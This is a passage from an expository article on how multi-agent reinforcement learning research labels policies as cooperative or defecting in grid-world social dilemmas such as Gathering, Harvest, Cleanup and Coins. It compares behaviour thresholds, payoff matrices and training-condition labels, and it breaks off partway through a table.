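# Defining cooperative and defecting policies in Markov-game social dilemmas

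## Why cooperation belongs to policies and not to single moves

In a social dilemma, each player can gain by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Shared fisheries and grazing land are familiar examples. Game theorists have long studied these dilemmas through small games in which each player picks one of two moves, "cooperate" or "defect". More recently, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, have built dilemmas that run for hundreds of steps. Players move around, gather apples, clean rivers and fire beams at one another, and no single action is labelled "cooperate". Before researchers can report that the programs cooperated, they have to decide which ways of playing count as cooperation, which as defection, and which as neither.

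### The two-move dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example of a social dilemma. In the version Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues give in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), the police hold two suspects apart and offer both the same deal. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the silent one serves three years. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so two suspects who reason this way each serve two years, though each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

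"Cooperate" here means staying silent, and "defect" means testifying. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* traces such names to the words that human players would use for their own behaviour. Four letters stand for the payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator the "sucker's" payoff S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four inequalities, which they take from earlier work, to say when such a game is a social dilemma:

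1. R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: two players earn more by cooperating throughout than by taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The fourth condition gives the reason to defect. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, which is usually called greed. If P > S, a player who expects the partner to defect does better by defecting too, which is called fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses these words only for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, not for emotions. The example payoffs that Leibo and colleagues print for the three classic dilemmas give the following differences.

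| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better to cooperate against a defector. In Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, and defection only protects against a partner who might defect. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) still sorts dilemmas this way.

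When the same two players meet repeatedly, it can be unclear whether their play as a whole is cooperative, even if every move is plainly C or D. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) compares three criteria for calling a whole run of play between learning programs cooperative. One requires only that the pair spend less than half its time in mutual defection, while another requires at least half its time in mutual cooperation. A run in which one player mostly exploits the other meets the first criterion but fails the second.

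### Games that unfold over many steps

In a Markov game, a state fully describes the situation at one step, for example where the players stand, which apples have grown and how dirty the river is. At every step, each player observes some part of the state and picks an action. The state and the players' joint action determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, for whatever the player observes.

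Players in such a game collect rewards along the way, so the measure of success is a discounted sum, the return:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are one player's rewards at successive steps from the starting state s, and E is the average over the randomness in the game and in the policies. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the default in the 2017 experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of a point earned now.

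V depends on the policies of all the players, so a policy has a definite return only once the other players' policies are fixed. The remaining player then faces an ordinary one-player decision problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that this stops being true when the other players are learning at the same time.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state that both players fully observe. A policy in this game is just the probability of playing C or D, so it makes little difference whether "cooperative" describes the move or the policy. The distinction starts to matter only when there are many states.

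### The rules of the five games

Five games recur in this literature. In all of them the players move square by square over a small grid.

In Gathering, from Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples worth one point each, and a picked apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the target from the game for a set time. Firing neither adds nor subtracts points, so a player's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself for a while. The designers can change how fast apples return and how long a target stays out. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) sets both at 25 steps.

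Wolfpack comes from the same 2017 paper. Two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are in range. A wolf can hunt alone or with its partner.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) give the rules of Coins in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players, each with a colour, move over a five-by-five grid on which coins of both colours appear. Picking up any coin earns a player one point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses two. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a smaller version in current use, played on a three-by-three grid with wrap-around edges. In this version, when both players land on the same coin, both gain a point and the player whose colour it has still loses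 two.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses five-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup, in which each apple is again worth one point. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot refills with probability 0.05 if at least three apples remain within two squares of it, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains, and 0 if none remain. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets.

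In Cleanup, waste collects in a river away from the apple orchard. The apples' growth rate falls linearly as waste builds up, reaching zero at a saturation point. Each episode begins just beyond that point, so no player can earn a reward until someone goes to the river and cleans it, and cleaning itself gives no reward.

The beam has different effects in different games. In Gathering, it temporarily removes a player. In the 2018 versions of Harvest and Cleanup, a hit takes 50 points from the target and one from the shooter. In the later version of Cleanup used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a hit takes 50 points and also removes the target for 25 steps, and players lose a point for cleaning as well. In the Harvest variant of *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a hit sends the target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. A finding about beam use in one version may therefore mean little in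 another.

### The 2017 definition

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one "said to implement" cooperation and the other defection. To test whether a game qualifies, they take a policy from each set and play them in every pairing. R is now the return to each player when both follow the cooperative policy, and P is the return when both follow the defecting one. When a cooperator meets a defector, S is the cooperator's return and T is the defector's. These four returns make up the empirical payoff matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if they satisfy the four inequalities from at least one starting state.

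The cooperative and defecting sets need not cover all policies. Leibo and colleagues explain that cooperativeness in long games usually comes in degrees, so a researcher has to set thresholds on a continuous measure, and policies between the thresholds belong to neither set. A Coins player that stands still for the whole episode is hard to classify for a different reason: it never harms its partner, but it never collects anything either. Under the definition, it can be left out of both sets.

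The definition also doesn't specify how to assign policies to the sets. The inequalities only check a labelling that somebody has already made. They rule out some labellings, since swapping the two labels in a valid dilemma makes R > P false. But two researchers could choose different sets for the same game, and both choices could satisfy the inequalities.

Later work has extended the definition but still treats cooperation as a property of policies. For groups, Hughes and colleagues replace the four payoffs with the average returns of cooperators and defectors at each possible number of cooperators. They keep the first two conditions and the requirement of either greed or fear, but have no counterpart to 2R > T + S. The original definition also assumes that two players in the same role earn the same. Demir and colleagues drop that assumption by giving each player its own R, P, S and T. *Dynamic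 Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) repeats the 2017 procedure of sorting policies into C and D before measuring payoffs, and *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to agents built from language models.

### What a two-move matrix leaves out

Leibo and colleagues give five reasons for moving beyond matrix games. First, real dilemmas extend over time. Second, the labels "cooperation" and "defection" apply to the policies that carry out a decision, and several policies may carry out the same one. In Wolfpack, some pairs learned to find each other and then hunt together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Third, cooperativeness can be a matter of degree, since a Gathering player may fire twice in an episode or two hundred times. Fourth, players' decisions are only roughly simultaneous, so a player who sees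 a rival turning to take aim can still step out of the line of fire. Fifth, players decide with partial information. In Gathering, they see 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, but cannot see a rival directly behind them.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, concede that repeated play, continuous choices and game trees can model some of these reasons without a Markov game. A sliding scale of contributions can represent degrees of cooperation, for instance, and a game tree can represent who knew what and when. In their view, the most important reason is that a player in a complex environment has to learn a whole policy to carry out its choice, and the course of that learning affects the outcome.

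The 2017 experiments by Leibo and colleagues support treating cooperation as a property of policies. Gathering and Wolfpack both yielded Prisoner's Dilemma payoff matrices (Wolfpack also yielded Chicken and Stag Hunt), so a theorist with only the matrix would expect similar behaviour in both games. But when the researchers gave the learning programs larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that extra capacity helps whichever behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. A payoff matrix does not include how hard each behaviour is to learn.

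This is good evidence that the matrix is too small a model. It does not show that single moves can't be labeled cooperative or defecting, because one could accept all of it and still call firing the beam defection and not firing cooperation. The rules of the games are better evidence against labeling single moves.

### The same move in different circumstances

In Harvest, a player picks any apple by stepping onto its square and gets one point for it, but the effect on regrowth depends on how many apples are left nearby. If the spot still has three or more neighbouring apples, another grows there after 20 steps on average. If it has only one, the average wait is 200 steps. If the player picks the last apple in the patch, none grows there again before the episode ends.

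Even a move as specific as taking the last apple in a patch can't be labelled defection on its own, because its effect depends on the timing and on the other players. At step 1,000 it harms nobody, since the map is about to reset. A player alone on the map harms only itself by taking the apple. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained a single learner on a forerunner of Harvest, and it learned to harvest sustainably with no partner to consider. If it had stripped the map, that would have been a mistake rather than defection. With other players present, the effect of taking the last apple depends on their policies. If the apple stays where it is and nobody touches the patch, an empty spot beside it has about a 92 per cent chance of refilling within 500 steps. If a rival is going to take the apple on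 the next step anyway, leaving it does not preserve the patch.

Shots also vary in their effects. In Gathering, a beam that hits nobody uses up a step and does no harm, while a second hit on a rival deprives that rival of apples, which looks like clear defection. In the forerunner of Harvest, where the beam removed a player for 25 steps, shooting hurt each target but helped the group. Perolat and colleagues watched the players learn to harvest so fast that they stripped the map and collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Later the players learned to shoot one another. With fewer of them harvesting at any moment, the apples lasted longer, and the group's total rose to slightly above its starting level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. Whether the shooting counts as defection depends on whether one is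 tracking the harm to each target or the effect on the group.

Even standing still, one of the eight actions in Wolfpack, is ambiguous. A wolf that stands still near the prey may be waiting for its partner, which is one of the two ways of cooperating that Leibo and colleagues observed, or it may just be failing to hunt. We can tell which only from the steps before and after. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) makes the general point that players in these games must learn "when and where to cooperate, not just whether to".

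### Acts that harm under any policy

Coins is the hard case for this argument because whenever a player picks up a coin of the partner's colour, the partner loses two points, regardless of when it happens or what anyone plans. The taker gains only one point, so the pair is a point worse off each time. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) think such cases are common. They suggest that environments contain some combinations of state and action that help or harm others "regardless of the particular policy details". Their everyday example is driving a car without a catalytic converter, which harms society wherever and whenever it happens.

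They also showed that a program can learn to identify such acts without being told which ones they are. The program learned to estimate the niceness of a partner's action, defined as the action's effect on the program's own future return. Over 100 episodes of Coins, the estimate averaged −0.35 when the partner picked up the wrong coin and stayed close to zero when the partner picked up its own coin or none.

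In Coins, a single move can be harmful in itself, so the claim that no act has a label of its own is too strong. But the label belongs to a move in a particular situation, since "step left" is harmless on most squares and makes the partner lose two points on one of them. In an episode that Eccles and colleagues examined closely, the estimates were also negative for steps that brought the player nearer to the partner's coin. Those steps take nothing, and they signal harm only because this player tends to take the coin next. They would not signal harm if the player always turned aside at the last moment, so their label depends on the player's policy.

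A single harmful act also doesn't make a policy a defecting one. A policy that takes one wrong coin in 500 steps differs from one that takes every wrong coin in reach. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a player that cooperates until its partner's gains from cheating pass a limit, then switches to a defecting policy for a while, then returns to cooperation. While defecting, it picks up coins of both colours. Learning programs paired with this player learned to cooperate, while those paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit their partner. If one wrong coin were enough to make a policy a defecting one, this player's policy would count as defecting even though it led the learning programs to cooperate.

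The other games have fewer acts of this kind. In Harvest, the harm done by taking an apple depends on the apples around it, so Eccles and colleagues had to count those neighbours when they wrote a measure of good conduct for the game by hand. In Cleanup, the free-rider's fault is not cleaning, so there is no harmful act to mark. Cleaning is closer to an act with a fixed value, but while waste in the river is above the saturation point, clearing one patch yields no apples unless somebody clears more. Eccles and colleagues write that pure cooperation and pure defection are "not obviously well-defined in general".

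Researchers therefore need a rule for labelling whole policies, even where some acts are plainly harmful, and they have used four. Under the first, a policy is cooperative if a number computed from its behaviour, such as beam shots per step, falls on the right side of a threshold. Under the second, it is cooperative if researchers trained it under conditions meant to produce cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a third rule, which counts policies as cooperative when they maximise the sum of both players' returns. Under the fourth, a policy defects if its player gains by leaving others worse off than they would have been under some baseline way of playing.

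## A policy is cooperative if its measured behaviour passes a threshold

Anyone with a recording of a Gathering match can count how often each player fired its beam, without access to the player's neural network, knowledge of its training or guesses about its aims. This is the main attraction of labelling policies by behaviour. Leibo and colleagues define the labels this way, saying that a policy implements cooperation or defection "by properties of the realizations it generates", meaning the play it produces.

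The method also works for players that no researcher has trained. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) sorts recordings of people playing Cleanup into "cooperate" and "defect" trajectories. People who contributed more than their peers collected fewer apples, while groups that contributed more collected more apples overall. Both findings support the measure, since cooperation should leave the individual worse off and the group better off. The sorted recordings also yield a Schelling diagram, which plots what a cooperator and a defector would each earn, given the number of other cooperators. The diagram meets the conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for a social dilemma.

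Counts of behaviour come in degrees, as cooperativeness in long games seems to, and they do not depend on the size of the rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* uses them for that reason. In one of its experiments, every reward shrinks steadily over 4,000 rounds of training, to about 2 per cent of its original size. Even if players behaved the same throughout, their returns would collapse, but the 

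share of coins they took in their own colour would not change.

### Two cut-offs and an unlabelled band

Leibo and colleagues turn a measurement into labels with a function α, the behaviour metric, which gives each policy π a number. In their example α stands for aggressiveness, so low scores are the cooperative ones. Two cut-offs, α_c and α_d, then do the sorting:

- if α(π) < α_c, the policy is cooperative;
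- if α(π) > α_d, the policy is defecting.

If α_c ≤ α_d, no policy can be in both sets. A policy that scores between the two thresholds has no label. If higher scores indicate cooperation, as with the number of river tiles cleaned, both inequalities reverse.

Suppose three Gathering policies fire 5, 50 and 200 shots in 1,000 steps, with both players active throughout. Their scores are 0.005, 0.05 and 0.2. With cut-offs at 0.02 and 0.1, the first policy counts as cooperative, the third as defecting, and the second as neither. If the researcher lowers the upper cut-off to 0.04, the second policy also counts as defecting, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

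The unlabelled band keeps doubtful cases out of the payoff matrix, so R, P, S and T come from policies that clearly differ. However, the labels may cover few of the policies that learning produces. A game can be a social dilemma between its most peaceful and most aggressive policies even if most trained players fall within the unlabelled band.

The definition does not specify the thresholds. Leibo and colleagues write that "we pick threshold values", but they give no numbers, and for their own payoff matrices they selected policies by training conditions instead. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) call a Cleanup policy a "Cleaner" if it performs the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode on average, and a "Free rider" otherwise, with no category in between. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the threshold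 is 5 per cent of a player's time.

Wei and colleagues do not derive the threshold of 50 from the rules of the game, and its meaning changes with those rules. In the harder of their two versions of Cleanup, the cleaning beam fails half the time. With their proposed training method, both players counted as cleaners in nine of ten runs of the harder version, compared with six of ten in the normal one. Part of that difference could arise because players must fire the beam about twice as often to clear the same waste.

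Sometimes a threshold can be based on the environment. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which agents built from language models draw on a shared resource. Its over-usage metric is the percentage of actions that exceed a sustainability threshold. That threshold depends on how much the resource can regrow, so nobody has to choose it by intuition. But it applies to single acts of harvesting, and researchers who want to label whole policies must still decide how much over-usage makes a policy a defecting one.

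### Beam shots in Gathering and lone captures in Wolfpack

For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues count a player's beam actions over a stretch of play and divide by the time during which both players were active. Dividing by total time would make a player seem less aggressive the more effective its attacks were, because a successful attack removes the target from the game. Suppose a player uses its beam 40 times in 1,000 steps and its rival is out of the game for 600 of them. The rate is 0.1 over the 400 steps with the rival present, but only 0.04 over all 1,000.

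The metric includes shots that miss. This is appropriate because Leibo and colleagues describe a defecting policy as one that makes frequent attempts to tag its rival, and a player with poor aim may be trying as hard as an accurate one. The metric does not distinguish a player who starts a fight from one who fires back.

For Wolfpack, the metric is two minus the average number of wolves per capture. Each capture involves one or two wolves, so the score is the proportion of captures made alone. If both wolves are within range for seven of ten captures, the average is 1.7 and the score is 0.3.

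This score depends on the policies of both wolves. A wolf that waits beside the prey for a partner who never arrives ends up with lone captures, just like a wolf that prefers to hunt alone. A wolf that never catches anything has no score. The score also depends on the capture radius. Leibo and colleagues found that a larger radius led to more wolves per capture and interpreted this as more cooperation. Some of the increase could be automatic, since a wider circle includes wolves that would have been just outside a narrower one.

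The Gathering score also depends on the other players, because a player may fire more at a rival that stands in its way. Formally, α is a function of the policy alone, but researchers measure it in play with particular partners on a particular map, so two laboratories could correctly give the same policy different scores.

### Harvesting and tagging in Harvest

In Harvest, cooperation consists largely of leaving apples alone, which is harder to count than shots. Perolat and colleagues therefore measured its results for the group. One measure is the sum of all players' rewards divided by the length of the episode. Another, which they call sustainability, is the average time at which players collect their apples. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a group that picks at a steady rate throughout has a sustainability of about 500, while a group that picks steadily but strips the map by step 400 scores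 about 200.

Perolat and colleagues measured tagging separately, with a score they call peace. It is the total number of steps that players spend in the game divided by the length of the episode, which is the average number of players not serving a time-out. With 12 players and no tagging, peace is 12. Each hit removes a player for 25 steps, so 100 hits over 1,000 steps would take away 2,500 player-steps and lower the score to 9.5, if no time-outs overlap.

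Peace and sustainability moved in opposite directions as the players went from stripping the map to tagging one another. Peace rose for about the first 900 episodes, as the players learned that tagging gained them nothing. A researcher who judged only by use of the beam would therefore have called them cooperative just as they began to ruin the resource. From about episode 1,500, peace fell while sustainability recovered. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes this kind of recovery to the exclusion of competing players rather than voluntary restraint. Sustainability, measured as the average time of collection, cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

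Perolat and colleagues also compared policies that tag with policies that do not, calling the two groups L and R. After 3,000 episodes of training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the others did, which fits the idea of tagging as defection. But the average return over all players was highest when seven players did not tag and the rest did. After 500 episodes, turning one more tagger into a non-tagger lowered everybody's returns, so "cooperator" would have been an odd name for a non-tagger, and the neutral letters were a sensible choice.

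*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) instead measures harvesting by time to depletion, the step at which the apples run out. In its experiments, this figure dropped while players learned to harvest efficiently, then rose and levelled off at 500, with apples lasting to the end of each episode. Once groups reach that ceiling, the metric does not distinguish those that harvest well from those that barely harvest. Average collection time has a different weakness, since a group that idles for 900 steps and then picks steadily through the last 100 would score about 950, nearly twice the score of a group that harvests steadily throughout.

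Hughes and colleagues also track the number of apples eaten, which leaves out what players lose to fines. In one of their Harvest experiments, players who disliked earning less than others fined the other players, and the apples lasted longer. The group ate more apples but lost so much in fines that Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient.

### Cleaning in Cleanup and coins in Coins

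Cooperation can be measured more directly in Cleanup, because it requires a visible act. Hughes and colleagues add up the waste cells that each player clears, while *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* counts cleaning actions. Firing at water that is already clean raises the action count but not the cell count, so the action count is closer to a measure of effort than of effect.

Even the number of cells cleaned is only loosely related to apple growth. In the version used by Hughes and colleagues, new waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river, the point at which apples stop growing. To keep waste at any constant level below that, players must clear about one cell every two steps. A group that keeps waste at 5 per cent must clear more at the start, but after that it cleans at the same rate as a group that keeps it at 35 per cent.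 Since apple growth falls linearly with waste, the first group's apples grow about seven times as fast.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine social-dilemma games with a tailored metric for each, scores Coins by the number of coins that players collect in their own colour. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* divides that number by all the coins collected. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. A player who takes 80 coins of its own colour and 80 of its partner's has a higher count than a slower player who takes 40 of its own and none of its partner's, but a lower share (50% against 100%).

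Guo and colleagues report that players trained only on their own rewards collected about 101 own-colour coins and had a return of 39, while players trained on a shared reward collected 164 and had a return of 164. Every own-colour coin adds a point to the pair's total and every wrong one takes a point away, so the first pair must have taken about 62 wrong coins. The raw count of own-colour coins leaves these out, so by that measure the first pair would only look slower at collecting their own coins.

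### High scores with low returns

Guo and colleagues computed their metrics for players trained in several ways, so behaviour can be compared with earnings. The Harvest metric is the number of apples left on the map, and the Cleanup metric is the number of polluted tiles cleaned. The table gives the results for Cleanup and for Harvest: Open, a map without internal walls. Under reward exchange, players keep a fixed share of each reward and divide the rest among the others. The reward-exchange metrics are for the share that performed best.

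| Training | Apples left (Harvest: Open) | Return (Harvest: Open) | Tiles cleaned (Cleanup) | Return (Cleanup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.91 | 67 | 9.28 | 0 |
| Common reward | 23.68 | 420 | 109.54 | 970 |
| Reward exchange | 28.57 | 393 | 106.71 | 1,780 |
| Altruistic (SVO at 90 degrees) | 37.67 | 255 | 99.08 | 1,411 |

In both games, the metric clearly separates players trained on their own reward from the others. Any cut-off between 1 and 23 apples would sort the four Harvest groups the same way, so a researcher would not have to defend an exact figure. When behaviour is the only evidence, a gap like this is probably the best justification for a threshold.

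Above the gap, the metric is a poor guide to the group's return. The altruistic Harvest players left the most apples and earned about 255, while the common-reward players left the fewest of the three and earned 420. (The difference between 420 and 393 is within the variation between runs.) Guo and colleagues also tested two Harvest maps with separate rooms, where the common-reward players again left fewer apples than the altruistic ones and earned more. In Cleanup, common reward and reward exchange led to almost the same amount of cleaning, but the reward-exchange players' return was over 80 per cent higher.

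The altruistic training explains the Harvest result. SVO stands for social value orientation, a term from psychology for how a person weighs their own gains against other people's. In this training, an angle expresses the balance between a player's own reward and the average reward of the others:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

The player receives its own reward minus a penalty for the distance between this angle and a target. With the target at 90 degrees, the penalty disappears only when the others earn something and the player earns nothing. Picking an apple earns the player a point but also moves the angle away from its target. Guo and colleagues observe that such players may deliberately leave apples for others and, in extreme cases, may collect none, which keeps the metric high; if every player does this, no apples are eaten.

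A high score for apples left can come from careful harvesting or from idleness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think the metric works well under typical conditions, when players earn rewards for the apples they collect. That defence is reasonable for selfish learners, who have no motive to stand idle. It is weaker for comparing methods meant to make players less selfish, because those methods change players' motive to collect apples.

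The Cleanup gap has a different cause. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully common reward makes it hard for players to learn which of their own actions produced it, and also lets some benefit from others' work, so keeping part of their own reward helps them learn. Whatever the explanation, a tile count measures only what players do at the river. It omits the other half of the job, which is walking to the orchard and picking what has grown.

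In two other games of the suite, selfish players scored higher on the metric than players trained with reward exchange. Coop Mining offers iron, which a player can dig alone for one point, and gold, which takes two to four players and gives each of them eight points. The metric is the amount of gold mined. Players trained with reward exchange scored 204 and those trained on their own reward scored 298, although the best reward-exchange return was 741 and the own-reward return was 446. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, the metric counts the "cooperate" tokens that players pick up. Reward-exchange players scored 50 with a return of 260, while own-reward players scored 59 with a return of 144. A threshold on either metric could label the group with the higher return as less cooperative.

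### Reading behaviour beside returns

Researchers who introduced these metrics could reply that they never meant them to stand alone. Leibo and colleagues recommend tracking behaviour "in addition to reward". Both Perolat and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues say that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed motives, and they report several. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* continues this practice, evaluating policies written by language models on efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

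*OpenSocialJax* uses the second reading to help distinguish free-riding from specialisation. In its version of Cleanup, five agents run by language models play a series of trials, and in some groups fewer agents end up doing the cleaning. The others may be free-riding, or the group may have divided its labour. The paper therefore compares the team's total cleaning and returns in the second and fifth trials. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level, and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. GLM-5.3-Flash is harder to classify because its cleaning declined only slightly, much like that of Claude Opus 5.5, but its returns fell.

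This answers the objection for anyone who wants to describe a group. It is less helpful for labelling policies, because in the formal device α alone decides the label. Letting returns influence the label weakens the later test for a sequential social dilemma, which requires mutual cooperation to yield higher returns than mutual defection. Finding that it does would mean little if a policy had to get high returns with its partners to be labelled cooperative.

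The objection is also stronger when the metric becomes a goal. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) uses the two cut-offs from Leibo and colleagues and makes the behaviour metric its "key benchmark for achieving cooperation". If the benchmark were the number of apples left on the map, a group could get a perfect score by never moving.

### How much labour, and how evenly shared

A less drastic remedy is to measure more of the behaviour. Wei and colleagues do this for Cleanup with two metrics based on Lⁱ, the number of steps in which player i performs the cleaning action. Their contribution metric C is the total of these numbers divided by the length of the episode. Their mutual metric M describes how evenly the players share the work. For two players it reduces to:

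M = 1 − |L¹ − L²| / (L¹ + L²)

M is 1 if both players clean equally often and 0 if one of them does all the cleaning. It has to be read together with C, because two players who each clean once in 1,000 steps also have an M of 1.

Wei and colleagues compared their own training method, which makes players value both the others' returns and an even distribution, with one that gives both players the average of their rewards. In the hard version of Cleanup, the two methods produced nearly the same amount of cleaning, with C at 0.30 and 0.28, or about 300 and 280 cleaning actions per episode. But M was 0.74 under their method, equivalent to a split of roughly 63 to 37, and 0 under the average reward, where one player did all the cleaning. The pair trained with their method earned about 310 points per episode, and the pair trained on the average reward earned about 180.

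M and C also changed separately when Wei and colleagues varied the players' preferences. A stronger preference for an even distribution raised M and left C roughly unchanged. Making players more altruistic raised both at first, but M fell sharply when altruism was extreme. Most of these differences would not have shown up on a single scale of "amount cleaned".

These results come from two players with an unreliable beam, so they do not establish that sharing the work is better in general. Hughes and colleagues found five-player groups in which two members did most of the cleaning and the group earned a large return. A threshold applied to each player would have labelled the other three free-riders. The contribution metric is also hard to apply to Harvest, which has no productive action to count. For that game, Wei and colleagues report only the total and the equality of rewards.

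The pair trained on the average reward is a difficult case for labels based on behaviour. The player that never cleaned kept nearly all the apples and is a free-rider by the 50-action rule. But in training it was rewarded with half of the pair's total however the apples were divided, so it had nothing to gain by exploiting its partner. A recording of the match would look the same if the player had been trained only on its own reward.

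## A policy is cooperative if it was trained to be

Some researchers label a policy cooperative or defecting according to the conditions in which it learned, such as the supply of apples, the actions open to the player or the reward it received. By this definition, a Cleanup player that never cleans would count as cooperative if it learned from the pair's average reward, and as defecting if it learned only from its own.

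Experimenters often label policies by how they were trained, even after defining a threshold. For their Gathering payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from worlds with plentiful apples or short time-outs, and defectors from worlds with scarce apples and long time-outs. They had already found that policies from plentiful worlds fired less often. They used that finding to choose the worlds, but they did not label each policy by its own firing rate. For Wolfpack, the cooperators learned with a wide capture radius and a large bonus for joint captures, and the defectors with a narrow radius and a small bonus.

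### From two training conditions to a payoff matrix

Once they have two sets of policies, researchers estimate R, P, S and T by playing matches. The procedure of Leibo and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train policies in two kinds of world, one that encourages cooperation and one that encourages defection.
2. For each of the two players, draw one cooperator and one defector.
3. Play the four possible pairings: two cooperators, two defectors, and a cooperator against a defector with either player in either role.
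4. Enter the players' rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
5. Repeat with new draws until the average in each cell settles.
6. Check whether the averages satisfy the four inequalities.

Suppose two cooperators earn 60 each on average (R) and two defectors earn 40 each (P). When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 25 (S) and the defector earns 80 (T). R is larger than both P and S, and 2R (120) is larger than T + S (105). Greed (T − R) is 20 and fear (P − S) is 15. Both are positive, so the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

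The same policies can earn different amounts in different worlds, so Leibo and colleagues computed a separate matrix for each combination of apple regrowth time and time-out length. Some of these matrices were not social dilemmas. Of the Gathering matrices that were, most were Prisoner's Dilemmas. According to Leibo and colleagues, fear arises in Gathering because two aggressive players take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a player that never fires at an aggressive rival gets none.

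This method is a form of empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers use simulation to estimate a game over a restricted set of strategies. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the field, says the results are directly relevant when the chosen strategies are representative of real behaviour. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) cautions that the chosen set is typically "a small slice" of all the strategies available. A payoff matrix for Gathering therefore covers only two kinds of trained policy and does not show what a player could earn with a policy outside both sets.

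### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

A full payoff table for seven players who each choose between two policies has 128 cells. Perolat and colleagues avoided such tables by using Schelling diagrams. If all players have the same abilities, a player's return depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate, so researchers need to test only eight kinds of group, from no cooperators to seven.

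The diagram has two curves. In the notation of *OpenSocialJax*, C(x) is a cooperator's average return when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) is a defector's. In a group of N players, the conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for a social dilemma become:

- C(N − 1) > D(0): players earn more when all cooperate than when all defect.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator earns more among cooperators than among defectors.
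- D(x) > C(x) when few others cooperate (fear), when many others do (greed), or both.

For two players, the diagram contains the same information as the matrix, because C(1) is R, C(0) is S, D(1) is T and D(0) is P. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defectors' curve is higher at both points. In Stag Hunt the curves cross, since defecting earns more than cooperating against a defector but less against a cooperator. In a larger group, a crossing of this kind marks the number of cooperators at which a player starts to do better by joining them.

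To draw the diagram, researchers must divide the policies into two groups. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* had to do this from observed play, because people have no training condition. Experimenters can label trained programs by their training condition before the programs play any matches.

### Changing the world, the reward or the prompt

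Experimenters have produced the two sets in several ways.

| Source | Game | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Gathering | Learned with plentiful apples or short time-outs | Learned with scarce apples and long time-outs |
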